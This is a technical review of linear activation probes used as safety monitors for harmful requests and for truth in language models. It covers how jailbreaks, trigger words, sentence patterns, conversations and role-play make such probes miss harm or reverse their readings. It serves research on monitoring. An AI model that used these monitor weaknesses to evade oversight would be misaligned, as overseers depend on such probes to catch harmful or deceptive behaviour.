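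Adding either direction to the activations of a harmless request makes the model refuse it, so refusals alone can't show that the directions do different things. Zhao and colleagues separated their effects by appending a question asking whether the request could cause harm, with instructions to answer "Certainly" or "No". For a request to make a cake, the model answers "No". Adding the harmfulness direction changes the answer to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction leaves it at "No". For a request to make a bomb, the model answers "Certainly", and adding the refusal direction changes the answer to "No".

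A reader of the team's own summary objected that answering "No" to a question isn't the same as declining to answer it. The cake result is weak evidence about the refusal direction, since a direction that only promotes "No" would give the same result whatever the model judged. The bomb result is more informative because the refusal direction produces "No" even though it is the wrong answer. This suggests that the refusal direction mostly controls the wording of the reply. The harmfulness direction pushes the answer the other way.

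Moving a probe's reading position by a few tokens can therefore turn a detector of harmful requests into a predictor of refusals. Ordinary training data won't reveal the change because the harmfulness and refusal labels nearly always agree. They differ when a jailbreak succeeds, which is when an operator most needs the probe. Zhao and colleagues found that some jailbreaks suppress the refusal signal while the harmfulness signal stays high. Latent Guard, a detector they built from the harmfulness signal, reached 75% accuracy on persuasion jailbreaks against Qwen2, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate model trained to screen requests.

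Latent Guard does less well on plain requests. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (Llorente-Saguer, 2026) measured its recall at 58% with a 1% false-positive rate, against 93% for Llama Guard 3. Reading the right token helps a probe catch jailbreaks that the refusal signal misses, but it doesn't make the probe the better detector overall.

Llorente-Saguer also compared two ways of reading the same layer in four small chat models. One used the activation at the last template token, and the other took the largest value of each activation entry across the prompt's tokens. The two harmfulness directions were about 73° apart, yet each still scored an AUROC between 0.91 and 0.99 on activations read the other way. If activations formed the round clouds of the Gaussian model, turning a probe by that angle would reduce an AUROC of 0.99 to about 0.75, so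 real activations evidently separate these prompts along more than one direction. But the prompts were all plain requests, on which harmfulness and refusal presumably coincide, so a probe for either would have done well.

### Where to read

On plain requests the last token is usually a good choice, because attention lets it gather information from everything before it. *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026) compared positions by F1 score, which combines recall with the share of alarms that are correct. On an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the last token scored 86.3, the average over all tokens 84.1 and the first token 80.6. The first token's score is a reason to be wary of the test data, because that token can't reflect anything that follows it. Its score can only come from how the prompts begin and from the mix of harmful and harmless cases.

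The chat template also improves detection. In the four chat models Llorente-Saguer tested, last-token probes caught 69% of harmful requests at a 1% false-positive rate when the input was the request alone, and 91% when the template surrounded it. Lie detection shows a similar effect. Von Klinski and colleagues started with a truth probe that read the last token of a statement. On models playing characters with false beliefs, its AUROC was 0.628, close to chance. Reading the end-of-turn token instead, which closes the model's reply, markedly improved the probe's performance.

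Other results suggest token position hardly matters. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) trained deception probes on true facts that followed honest or dishonest instructions, and varied the tokens, the layer, the facts and the wording of the instruction. The choice of tokens explained under 1% of the variance in performance, while the instruction explained about 71%. This is consistent with a signal that persists through the text, like the task identity signal. However, the training texts contain no lies that the model decides on halfway through a reply, and a probe could not detect such a lie at the start of the reply.

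The last token isn't always a safe default either. *Monitoring the Internal Monologue* (2026) found that when models reason at length, the maximum or average over tokens gives a stable harmfulness score but the last token doesn't. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) uses only the last token before the end of the turn for its simplest deception probes, and the whole final exchange for its larger ones.

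Probes that read a fixed position fail most clearly on jailbreaks that bury a harmful request in other text. In *Before the Last Token*, Doda (2026) trained probes on the final token of plain prompts in three open models. The probes caught about 95% of plain harmful requests, but 64 to 87% of the same requests when a jailbreak surrounded them. A probe with a much wider internal layer didn't reliably do better. In all 279 missed prompts where Doda could locate the original request, the same probe flagged harm at the request's tokens, but the signal had dropped below the threshold by the final token.

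When a single high-scoring token was enough to flag a prompt, the probe caught every jailbreak but also flagged every harmless prompt from XSTest, a test suite of safe requests that contain alarming words, such as "How can I kill a Python process?" Doda had trained the probe only on final tokens, where the model has already processed the whole request. At the word "kill", the model hasn't yet processed what the user wants to kill, and the activation there contains a lot of information about the word itself.

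### How activations keep the words

Each token enters the residual stream as a fixed vector for that word, and later layers add to this vector without necessarily erasing it. Attention copies information about the word to later tokens. This happens even in an untrained model with random weights, because random vectors still distinguish one word from another.

A simplified case shows what a linear probe can do with this. Suppose that attention in an untrained model just averages over the prompt. The activation at the last token of an n-word prompt is then

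h = (1/n) Σ c_v u_v

where c_v is the number of times word v occurs and u_v is a fixed vector for that word. The probe's score becomes

w·h + b = (1/n) Σ c_v (w·u_v) + b.

This is a bag-of-words classifier, which gives each word a weight, here w·u_v, and ignores word order. Because w has thousands of dimensions, training can set the weights of a few hundred informative words almost independently. The probe can then recognise harmful vocabulary even if the model does not represent what the text means.

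Maruyama, Pace and colleagues observed something close to this in *Harmfulness directions in Olmo*. They took 39 snapshots of Olmo 3 7B, an open language model, from the start of training to the finished chat model. In each snapshot, they found harmfulness directions for seven categories, such as violence and financial crime, by subtracting the average activation for harmless instructions from the average for harmful prompts. On new prompts from the same datasets, these directions already had an AUROC of about 0.9 near random initialisation, so most of their apparent success in the finished model didn't require the model to learn anything.

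The team then had a language model reword the test prompts without changing their meaning. In the early snapshots, the AUROC for some categories fell to between 0.6 and 0.8. It stayed near its ceiling for violence and privacy, even at initialisation, so the rewording must have left other cues in place. On a stricter test set, where the harmless prompts copied the sentence structure of the harmful ones, the AUROC was near chance for the untrained model (an earlier draft gives 0.5 to 0.7) and rose over training. The finished model has therefore learned something about harm beyond vocabulary, which the usual test can't measure.

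The early directions also failed to steer the finished model. Adding them to its activations produced incoherent text or no reliable change in refusals. Directions from about 100,000 training steps onwards began to shift refusals predictably.

Truth probes don't necessarily share this problem. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) trained four kinds of probe on statements about classes of animals. All four reached an AUROC of 1.0 on Llama 3.1 8B, but only 0.50 to 0.58 when the model's weights were random. True and false statements of this kind presumably reuse the same animals and classes, so a probe couldn't separate them by vocabulary alone.

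### Sentence patterns and trigger words

The stricter test set in the Olmo study came from Wang, Wei and colleagues' *False Sense of Security* (2025). They trained probes on the last token's activation in the final layer, using harmless instructions from Alpaca and harmful prompts from either BeaverTails or ForbiddenQuestions. The probes were about 99% accurate on held-out prompts from the same sources. They then tested the probes on harmful prompts from AdvBench and HarmBench and harmless ones from Dolly, none of which were used in training. The table gives the share of each collection that the probes flagged in two of the seven models.

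| Model | Harmful training prompts | AdvBench (harmful) | HarmBench (harmful) | Dolly (harmless) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | BeaverTails | 41.7% | 29.0% | 14.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | ForbiddenQuestions | 15.2% | 7.5% | 5.8% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | BeaverTails | 16.7% | 13.0% | 14.4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | ForbiddenQuestions | 0.4% | 0.5% | 5.4% |

In the last row, the probe flags harmless prompts about ten times as often as harmful ones. The larger model does no better than the smaller one, and Wang and colleagues saw similar failures at other layers and in models without chat training. The information was available, because three of these models labeled at least 96.5% of the AdvBench and HarmBench prompts as harmful when asked directly.

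The form of the sentences is a likely cause, though the team did not isolate it. ForbiddenQuestions consists of questions and Alpaca consists of instructions, so a probe could separate the two almost perfectly by distinguishing questions from instructions. It would then classify AdvBench prompts as harmless, because they are instructions too.

Llorente-Saguer's results fit this explanation. The harmful training prompts, from AdvBench, were instructions like the harmless ones, from Alpaca, and directions fitted on them transferred well to HarmBench and to another collection of harmful requests. The AUROC was 0.96 on each when the harmless prompts came from Alpaca. A probe can also have a high AUROC but low accuracy at a fixed threshold, so the two studies disagree less than they seem to. Llorente-Saguer first had to remove a much simpler cue. Every AdvBench prompt ends in a full stop and almost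 no Alpaca prompt does, so checking for a full stop separates them with an AUROC above 0.99. When no template follows the prompt, a last-token probe reads that full stop.

To test whether probes respond to sentence patterns, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o replace the dangerous words in harmful prompts while keeping the sentence structure, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". Probes trained on the original prompts flagged 63 to 92% of these harmless versions as harmful. When GPT-4o then rephrased the harmless versions, the probes correctly classified 83 to 100% of them as harmless. Wang and colleagues concluded that the probes depend heavily on instructional patterns, the typical phrasing of harmful prompts.

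The first half of this experiment provides stronger evidence than the second. The high flag rate on harmless sentences is hard to explain unless the probes respond to phrasing, although some replacements were odd enough to make the meaning unclear (the instructions to GPT-4o suggest turning "launder money" into "lauder clothes"). The recovery after rephrasing might only show that the probes classify anything unfamiliar as harmless, as they did with most of AdvBench and HarmBench in the earlier test. The experiment didn't include rephrased prompts that were still harmful, which would have settled this.

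The other shortcut the team identified is trigger words, which are common in harmful prompts. The probes flagged 40 to 80% of the safe prompts in XSTest. He, Sel and colleagues (2026), in *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs*, found the same problem in probes designed for real monitoring, which screen for help with biological and chemical weapons while a model is writing. Technical terms in legitimate scientific conversations set off false alarms, even though the training data for earlier probes of this kind had included many such conversations.

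### One pair of requests

Consider two requests about the same objects.

- Harmful: "How do I hide a tracker in my ex's car?"
- Harmless: "How do I find the tracker my ex hid in my car?"

Suppose a vocabulary probe scores a request by adding up learned word weights: 1.5 for "tracker", 0.8 for "ex", 0.7 for any form of "hide", 0.2 for "car" and zero for every other word. It then subtracts 2 and flags the request if the result is above zero. The harmful request scores 1.5 + 0.8 + 0.7 + 0.2 − 2 = 1.2. The harmless one contains the same four words, so it also scores 1.2. The probe flags both, and no threshold can separate them.

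The same probe misses a harmful request in plainer words. "How can I see where she drives without her knowing?" contains none of the weighted words and scores −2. The probe would still have an excellent AUROC if the training data had paired trackers only with stalking and the test data came from the same source.

To separate the pair, a probe needs information about who is hiding the tracker from whom. A model can compute this by combining the verb, its subject and its object, but only after it has processed the relevant words. In the harmless request, "tracker" comes before "my ex hid", so the activation at "tracker" can reflect "find" but not the later phrase. "Find" might be enough here, but a probe at the end of the request can use the whole sentence. The reading position therefore limits how much information a probe can use beyond the words themselves.

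### What the checks can establish

The easiest check is to train a classifier on the text alone and compare it with the probe. On some tasks, the text is nearly enough. Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, used single words and pairs of adjacent words to detect toxicity and jailbreaks with an AUROC of 0.90 to 0.98. For sentiment, where a phrase like "not bad" is positive, they got 0.83 from words and 0.97 from activations. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) found that a text classifier came within 0.01 to 0.08 of probes for sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear.

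If a probe and a word-based classifier score the same, the test can't distinguish them. The probe may still rely on something other than words, since two methods can reach the same answers in different ways. Wang and colleagues' comparison has this limit. Their word-sequence classifiers scored between 84 and 100%, mostly above 95%, but on prompts from the same collections as the training data, where almost any method succeeds.

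Comparing probes with word classifiers on new or deliberately misleading text is more useful. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025), a word classifier trained on synthetic conversations did significantly worse than the probe on new datasets. *Structured but Silent* (2026) used probes to identify which capabilities a request calls for, a label unrelated to harm. On ordinary requests to Llama 3.1 8B, the probes got every part of the label right 94% of the time and a bag-of-words classifier 83%. On 220 requests with misleading wording, the probes fell to 60% and the classifier to 39%. The probes clearly used more than words, but misleading wording still made them much less accurate.

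A probe's lead over a text classifier can also vary with the test set. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) trained harmfulness probes on XSTest, which pairs each group of safe prompts with unsafe prompts that use the same alarming words. On groups held out from training, the probes for four models reached an AUROC of 0.88 to 0.93, against 0.73 for the best text classifier. On OR-Bench, another benchmark, the probes scored 0.67 to 0.84 and the text classifier 0.64, so the lead ranged from 0.03 to 0.20. The probes flagged 59 to 81% of the toxic prompts in OR-Bench, but also 29 to 42% of the harmless prompts that sound harmful. A developer who measured false alarms only on ordinary Alpaca instructions would have missed this, because the probes flagged at most 3% of those.

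A probe may beat a bag-of-words classifier by a wide margin without detecting harmfulness, because it can use word order, sentence form or tone, which the classifier can't detect. Comparing the probe with stronger text classifiers, such as ones that use word sequences or sentence embeddings, checks for more of these cues but not all of them.

Running the same probe on an untrained model tests whether the data can be separated without any learned understanding. If the probe scores high, as in the Olmo study, its success on that data is little evidence about what the trained model has learned. A low score does not rule out a probe that relies on vocabulary. Training places related words near each other in activation space, so a probe on the trained model can learn a family of alarming words and recognise members that were not in the probe's training data. The same kind of probe would fail on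 random weights, because the untrained model's representations of "bomb" and "grenade" are unrelated.

Matched pairs use the same words in both classes, which makes it harder for a probe to rely on vocabulary. The probes in *The Entanglement Wall* ranked closely matched requests much less accurately than a broad mix. But matching is rarely complete. The text classifier's 0.73 on XSTest shows that the remaining words, such as "person" and "Python process", still help distinguish the classes. Editing only one class can also add a new cue. When Maruyama, Pace and colleagues used the rephrased harmless prompts from Wang and colleagues, the untrained model's AUROC rose again because the two classes now differed in sentence form.

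The choice of prompts to compare also matters. Llorente-Saguer reported an AUROC of at least 0.975 with XSTest's safe prompts as the harmless class, but the harmful prompts came from AdvBench and similar collections, not from XSTest's own contrasts. This tests for false alarms on safe prompts that contain alarming words, but the probe can still use differences in style between the collections to separate the classes.

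The instruction pairs for deception probes are more closely matched than any of these, because only the instruction before the reply differs. The probe can't use the reply's vocabulary as a shortcut, but attention can still carry information about the word "dishonest" from the instruction into the reply's tokens. A probe that detects this information would pass the matched test perfectly.

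## How context turns or reverses a probe's direction

A probe that has learned to detect truth instead of vocabulary can still fail when the context changes how the model separates true statements from false ones. True and false statements may then differ along a new direction, or along the old one with the sign reversed. Researchers have measured both effects mainly with truth probes, because a statement like "The salmon is a fish" is much easier to label than a deceptive reply.

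### Angles between truth vectors

Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma (2026), in *How Context Shapes Truth*, measured how far the separation turns when a passage of text accompanies a statement. They wrote four prompts for each statement, telling the model to support it or to refute it, with and without the passage. They then recorded the activation at the last token of each prompt, just before the model began its reply. A reply counts as true if it supports a true statement or refutes a false one. At each layer, the truth vector for statement k is the difference

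v_k = a_k,true − a_k,false

and the angle between the vector with context (c) and the vector with no context (nc) is

θ_k = arccos( v_k,c · v_k,nc / (‖v_k,c‖ ‖v_k,nc‖) ).

The team averaged this angle over all the statements in a dataset. They tested four chat models with 3 to 12 billion parameters (Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral Nemo 12B, Qwen3 4B and SmolLM3 3B). Their material included fact-checked claims with their evidence, claims about films with a synopsis, and summaries of legal bills.

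In all four models, the average angle was close to 90° in the early layers, where probes also classify truth poorly. It then fell sharply, though never to zero, and reached its minimum near layer 15 in Llama and Mistral and between layers 20 and 25 in the two smaller models. In the later layers it stayed level on most datasets and rose on a few. Context therefore turns the truth vectors least in the middle layers, which most safety probes use.

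The angle depends on the content of the passage. The ConflictQA dataset has two versions, one with passages that agree with what a model learned in training and one with passages that contradict it. The contradicting passages consistently produced larger angles, and in three of the models the angle kept growing in the later layers. In Llama's final layer, contradicting passages turned the truth vectors 13 to 22° further than irrelevant text did, whether random characters or a passage meant for another statement. Agreeing passages turned them anywhere from 10° less to 2.5° more than irrelevant text did. The gap was smaller in Qwen and SmolLM, at most 8.5°.

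Angles near 90° look alarming, but these are angles for single statements, and a probe relies on what many statements have in common. Suppose each truth vector is the sum of a shared part m and a part peculiar to the statement, √3 times as long as m. Suppose also that adding a passage leaves m alone and replaces the peculiar part with an unrelated one. Unrelated vectors in a space of thousands of dimensions are almost perpendicular, so

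cos θ_k ≈ ‖m‖² / (‖m‖² + 3‖m‖²) = 1/4

and every statement's vector turns by about 76°. A probe fitted to many statements averages out the peculiar parts and points along m, with or without the passages. The probe has lost almost nothing.

The average angle can also hide a complete failure. A true reply supports a true statement but refutes a false one, so each truth vector contains the difference between supporting and refuting as well, as +s for true statements and −s for false ones. Let s be perpendicular to m and three times as long, and let the context reverse m while leaving s unchanged. The vector for a true statement goes from m + s to −m + s, which gives

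cos θ_k = (9 − 1) / (9 + 1) = 0.8

or an angle of only 37°. The angle is the same for false statements. But over equal numbers of true and false statements s cancels out, and the direction that separates true replies from false ones has turned by 180°.

The angle between a probe's fixed direction and the difference between the class averages in the new context determines the probe's AUROC. Adarsh and colleagues show that context changes the geometry of truth, and that contradiction changes it more. Testing whether a probe still works after this change requires fitting it in one context and applying it in another.

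### A conversation that reverses the probe

Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) did this with the 27-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*. They used two kinds of yes/no question. Generic questions, such as "Can sound travel through the vacuum of space?", have answers that should not depend on the conversation. Topic questions are about the subject of a particular conversation, such as "Do you experience qualia?" (conscious experiences) after a discussion of the model's consciousness. They paired every question with a rewritten version that had the opposite answer, so "yes" and "no" were correct equally often.

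They appended each question to a conversation twice, with "Yes" and with "No" prefilled as the model's answer, and recorded the activation at that word. A logistic regression learned from the generic questions to tell factual answers from non-factual ones. If φ(q, a) is the probe's score for answer a to question q, with a⁺ the factual answer and a⁻ the other one, the margin is

margin = Σ [φ(q, a⁺) − φ(q, a⁻)]

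summed over the questions in a set. A positive margin means that factual answers score higher on balance, and a negative one means that the ranking has reversed. A shift that moves both answers to a question equally cancels out. Such a shift did occur in the consciousness conversation, where all answers moved somewhat towards the non-factual side. Because the margin is a sum, it can also be negative when only some of the questions have reversed.

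In a preliminary experiment, the team fitted the probe on questions with no preceding conversation, then tested it after a short script. In the script, the user announces that it is opposite day and asks for the opposite of every real answer. Two example questions with wrong answers follow. On new science questions, the separation shrank after the announcement and reversed after the examples. A probe for ethical and unethical answers reversed in the same way.

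The probe may have learned to detect appropriate answers, which are also the factual ones unless a user asks for wrong answers. Lampinen and colleagues therefore added opposite-day versions of the generic questions to the training data and refitted the probe, so that it had to find a direction that separates factual from non-factual answers whichever kind the model is supposed to give. This is the usual way to deal with a confounder, and it worked for opposite day.

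The repair did not carry over to longer conversations. The team replayed two scripts to the model as if it had taken part in them. One was a published conversation about a model's consciousness. In the other, the model describes the spiritual power of chakras and ends up calling itself a god. Topic questions for this second script have less debatable answers than questions about consciousness. In both conversations, the margin stayed positive for generic questions and turned negative for topic questions. The original probe, fitted without the opposite-day data, gave fairly similar results.

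The model's own answers also changed. The table gives Lampinen and colleagues' figures for the share of questions the model answered correctly in each context.

| Questions | No conversation | Opposite day | After consciousness | After chakras |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 11.8% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| The model's identity | 90.0% | 26.7% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 45.5% | 36.4% | not reported |
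| Chakras | 77.8% | not reported | not reported | 0% |

A reversal that affects only some questions is harder to repair than one that affects them all. On opposite day, an operator could flip the sign of the probe's scores to recover its original ranking. After the chakras conversation, flipping the sign would correct the scores for chakra questions but make those for physics questions wrong. An operator who tested the probe on a few known facts during the conversation would also miss the problem.

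The generic questions stayed stable partly because of how Lampinen and colleagues chose the layer. They tested the probe on held-out generic questions in several contexts, including the target conversations, which favoured layers where those questions stay separable. This choice cannot explain the whole contrast, because the results were similar across layers from about a third of the way through the network onward, where factuality first becomes reliably readable.

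### What makes the sign change

A replayed script is off-policy because someone else wrote the model's lines. To test whether this matters, the team held the consciousness conversation live with Gemma, keeping the user's messages as close to the original as Gemma's replies allowed. The topic questions reversed in much the same way. Developers can therefore use written scripts to look for such reversals, without first getting the model to produce the conversation.

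The sign can also change back quickly. In another script, two copies of a language model argue opposite sides of whether they are conscious. After a few turns, the probe's reading of the consciousness questions switched back and forth with the side the model was playing. Lampinen and colleagues take this as evidence of role-play rather than a lasting change in the model's knowledge.

The team then added one exchange to the end of the chakras conversation, in which the user says that the model is being evaluated and the model criticises its earlier answers. The margin for topic questions moved substantially towards the factual side but did not become positive. The margin for generic questions shrank, which the team had not expected. The model still answered 94.8% of the generic questions correctly, so a probe's signal can weaken while the model's behaviour stays the same.

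Openly fictional text had much less effect. When the model wrote a story at the user's request about a civilisation inside the sun, the probe's readings for questions on that subject hardly moved. A story about a language model that shares Gemma's name and becomes conscious moved them somewhat more, but still far less than the conversations did. False claims in the context are evidently not enough on their own to reverse the probe.

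The 12-billion-parameter Gemma showed similar but weaker reversals, and the 4-billion-parameter version showed little change. The smallest model may have changed less because its representation of truth is more stable, or because it makes less use of a long conversation. Outside the Gemma family, the team reproduced only the opposite-day result, in Qwen3 14B. That model answered just 52% of the consciousness questions correctly with no prior conversation, so there was no reliable baseline for measuring a change.

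### Finding the direction without labels, and pushing along it

One might suspect that the labels are to blame, because a supervised probe can learn whatever happens to match them. Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS) looks for a truth direction without using labels. It takes pairs of texts that give opposite answers, x⁺ and x⁻, and computes a probability of truth p for each. It then chooses the direction that minimises the average of

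[1 − p(x⁺) − p(x⁻)]² + min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}².

The first term is small when the two probabilities add up to one, as they should for a claim and its denial. The second is small when one of them is close to zero, which rules out the useless solution of assigning 0.5 to every statement. The formula doesn't refer to truth, so any other property that differs consistently within the pairs could also satisfy it.

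Lampinen and colleagues ran CCS, which trains a probe without labels, 100 times and kept the 70 runs that classified at least 90% of held-out generic questions correctly with no conversation in context. The directions from these runs usually did better than chance on the topic questions too, but after the conversations they were often at or below chance. Unlike the supervised probe, they often fell below chance on the generic questions as well, so training without labels made the probe more fragile.

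The team also tested whether context changes the effect of intervening on a direction. They fitted a direction that predicts, from the token before the answer, whether the model will say "Yes", and pushed the activations along it. With no conversation, this made the model more likely to answer yes. After the chakras conversation, the same push made it more likely to answer no on the chakra questions. On the consciousness questions, the push kept its usual effect even after the long conversation, so a developer who tested only those questions would have missed the reversal.

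The steering experiments do not show that the factuality direction itself influences the model's answers, because the probe reads that direction at the answer token, when the answer is already fixed. Lampinen and colleagues acknowledge this and other limitations. They studied few conversations and concepts because each conversation needs its own set of questions, asking a question may itself change the role the model is playing, and they have not identified the mechanism behind the reversals. Their results show that a truth probe can reverse in a natural-looking conversation, but not how often this happens in ordinary use.

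### Contexts that leave the direction usable

In other experiments, some truth directions still worked when the context changed. Bao and colleagues, in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, trained probes on short factual statements and applied them to Llama 3.1 8B as it processed a passage followed by a question and an answer, or a news article followed by a summary. The probes transferred to science questions, yes/no questions and summaries, although their training data contained no passages.

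The probes did almost equally well on a multiple-choice question whether the five solved questions before it were all answered correctly or the last three were answered wrongly. In the opposite-day script, however, an instruction and two wrong answers reversed a probe. This may be because the script gives the model a rule and examples of it, while the wrong multiple-choice answers follow no rule that the model could apply to the next question. The two tests also used different models, so the comparison is only suggestive.

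In these experiments, a probe is often said to transfer if it does better than chance, which can be far from good enough for a monitor. Bao and colleagues had Llama answer trivia questions and filtered the answers with a probe trained on statements. The probe kept 80.3% of the answers, and the share that were correct rose from 55.3% before filtering to 64.1% after. It therefore rejected about 35% of the wrong answers and 7% of the right ones.

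The choice of passages also limits what the experiment can show. A science passage normally matches what the model learned in training, so a probe that responded only to that knowledge could still do well on the questions. The summaries are a better test because the model is less likely to have learned the details of a particular news article in training.

The best-known case for a stable truth direction comes from Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, who began with a failure. Probes trained on statements such as "Berlin is the capital of Germany" often failed on statements with "not" in them. Bürger and colleagues explained this with two directions, a general one, t_G, that separates true from false in every statement, and a second one, t_P, whose sign depends on whether the statement contains a negation. The vector from false to true is then roughly t_G + t_P for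 affirmative statements and t_G − t_P for negated ones. If t_G and t_P are perpendicular, the angle θ between these two vectors is given by

cos θ = (‖t_G‖² − ‖t_P‖²) / (‖t_G‖² + ‖t_P‖²).

When t_G and t_P are equally long, θ is 90° and a probe trained only on affirmative statements can't tell true negated statements from false ones. When t_P is longer, the probe tends to score false negated statements as more true than true ones. A single word of context can therefore turn the separating direction by a large angle without changing t_G. A probe trained on both affirmative and negated statements can find t_G.

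A classifier built on this idea was trained only on simple statements, but it was about 94% accurate on 52 scenarios in which a model gives true or false answers after some preliminary context. An early summary of *Truth is Universal* reported accuracies of 79% for logistic regression and 73% for CCS on the same scenarios. The summary left longer contexts to future work. In reply to a reader, it also acknowledged that t_G might be a combination of other features, which might no longer be correlated in a different kind of text.

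Probes generalize better to negated statements in more capable models. Bao and colleagues trained probes on affirmative statements about six topics and tested them on the negated versions, counting any AUROC above 0.5 as a success. The probes failed on every topic in Llama 2 7B, succeeded on four in Llama 3.1 8B, and succeeded on all six in the chat version of Llama 3.1 70B. Scale therefore seems to help with negation but worsen reversals over a conversation, since probe readings reversed most strongly in the larger Gemma models.

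A change of format can shift a probe's scores without changing its direction. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026), a truth probe trained on plain text separated true from false statements inside a chat template almost as well as a probe trained for that setting. Only the offset of its scores changed. The researchers therefore compared differences between scores rather than absolute values, which is possible in an experiment but not for a monitor that must raise an alarm on a single reply.

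Findings differ on whether truth directions carry over even between tasks. Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) compared tasks in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* and concluded that each has its own truth direction.

### Truth relative to the context

Whether a probe ought to change its reading depends on what it is supposed to measure. After the false premise "December is not during the winter for New York", a reader might still hold that New York's days are shortest in December, or might accept the premise for the sake of argument and conclude the opposite. Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024), in *Truth-value judgment in language models*, distinguish three things a probe could be reading:

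- a prior belief, which ignores the context;
- a conditional belief, which takes the context to be true;
- a marginal belief, which weighs the context by how plausible the model finds it.

To tell these apart, they put premises before a hypothesis and labelled each premise as correct or incorrect in the prompt. In one example, the premise is about New York's winter and the hypothesis is about the month with the shortest days. They trained some probes on hypotheses alone and others on hypotheses with premises, reading activations at the full stop after "correct" or "incorrect". They tested Llama 2 7B and 13B and two versions of OLMo 7B.

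At every layer where probes trained without premises did better than chance, their outputs also changed in response to premises, so no layer gave a pure prior belief. At layer 14 of the smaller Llama, a logistic regression probe gave hypotheses an average probability of 0.75 when the premises supported them and 0.25 when the premises contradicted them. When the prompt described the supporting premises as incorrect, the average fell only to 0.61. The probe's output therefore falls between a conditional belief, which would have changed more in response to the word "incorrect", and a marginal belief, which would not have changed at all.

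A second dataset shows most directly what happens when a model can learn the truth only from its prompt. Each hypothesis describes a picture that the model is not shown, such as "The children are wet", and the premise gives another description of the same picture. A logistic regression probe trained on hypotheses without premises can learn little more than which descriptions tend to be true. Yet when Schouten and colleagues tested it with premises, it reached 85% accuracy, compared with 95% for a probe trained with premises. On the science questions, the two probes reached 93% and 96%. The model had inferred from the premises whether the picture descriptions were true, and it represented much of the result along a direction that the probe had learned without premises.

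The probes were more accurate than consistent. On the picture task, the probe with 85% accuracy gave hypotheses that follow from their premise an average probability of 0.67 when the prompt described the premise as correct and 0.75 when it described the premise as incorrect. Mentioning children in water raised the score for the hypothesis that the children were wet, even when the prompt denied that they were in water.

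Irrelevant text also moved the scores. Schouten and colleagues compared these shifts with the average effect of a relevant premise. For the layer-14 probe trained without premises, replacing the premise with random characters moved the score by 0.89 times that average, and replacing it with a distracting sentence moved it by 0.85 times. Training with premises reduced these figures to 0.43 and 0.56. Increasing model size from 7 to 13 billion parameters did not consistently reduce them. CCS was again the least reliable method. It did not always converge, and after training without premises, its accuracy on the science questions was 71% at one layer and 34% at another.

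The team also found evidence that a premise's position along the truth direction affects how the model assesses later sentences. In the larger Llama, they moved the activations of an affirmed premise towards "false" in layers 8 to 14. The probability of hypotheses that follow from the premise then fell by up to about ten percentage points, and the probability of hypotheses that contradict it rose.

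Many of the conflicting results make sense if a truth direction learned from isolated sentences picks up both stored knowledge and support from the context. Bao and colleagues' passages mostly agree with the facts, so the two sources agree and the probe transfers. In ConflictQA, the passages contradict the model's stored knowledge, and the angles grow. By the end of the chakras conversation, the context supports false answers about chakras but has no bearing on sound in a vacuum, which would explain why only the chakra questions reversed. A story labelled as fiction gives the model little reason to apply its claims outside the story.

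This account is an inference from results on different models, obtained with different methods, and two of Lampinen and colleagues' results do not fit it well. The opposite-day script reversed the original probe's readings on science questions, even though the script contained no information about those questions. In the argument about consciousness, the probe's reading switched with the speaker, even though evidence for both sides accumulated steadily. Both results would make more sense if the probe partly tracks the answer expected from the character the model is playing.

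Both explanations lead a developer to the same test. The test questions need to be about the subject of the conversation and have verifiable answers, because known facts about physics would not have revealed the reversal in the chakras conversation. The developer should ask them at several points, since one exchange can change the probe's reading. The developer should also measure false alarms after irrelevant text of similar length, because such text can move the scores almost as much as a relevant premise.

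## Why a reversed score does not show that the model lost or hid the truth

The opposite-day script reversed a truth probe's score by changing which answers the model was supposed to give. A developer who saw only the reversed score and concluded that the model had lost the truth or learned to hide it would be assuming that the probe measured truth. Jayabahu designed a game to test that assumption.

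### One probe, two possible labels

In the game, the system prompt states a secret bit, for example that an access flag is set to 1. The user claims to be an ally or a rival and asks for the value. The model should tell an ally the true bit and a rival the opposite. In the main version, the user also supplies a letter code, such as L for 0 and K for 1, and the model must reply with one letter. The code changes randomly between trials, so a probe cannot find the bit by detecting which letter the model is about to write. The probe reads the last token of the prompt and learns to classify the true bit as 0 or 1.

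On ally trials, the true bit and the prescribed answer are always the same, so training a probe to detect either one produces the same weights. It is therefore impossible to tell from the training data which of the two the probe has learned, a situation Jayabahu calls perfect aliasing.

On rival trials the two labels are always opposite, so the AUROC of this probe for the true bit and its AUROC for the prescribed answer must add up to one. To prove this, let s₁ be the score of a random rival trial whose true bit is 1, and s₀ the score of one whose true bit is 0. Ties count as half. For the prescribed answer the two groups swap places, which gives

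AUROC(true bit) = P(s₁ > s₀) + ½ P(s₁ = s₀)

AUROC(prescribed answer) = P(s₀ > s₁) + ½ P(s₁ = s₀)

Sum = P(s₁ > s₀) + P(s₀ > s₁) + P(s₁ = s₀) = 1.

Take four invented rival trials.

| Rival trial | True bit | Prescribed answer | Probe's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0.2 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 0.6 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| D | 0 | 1 | 0.9 |

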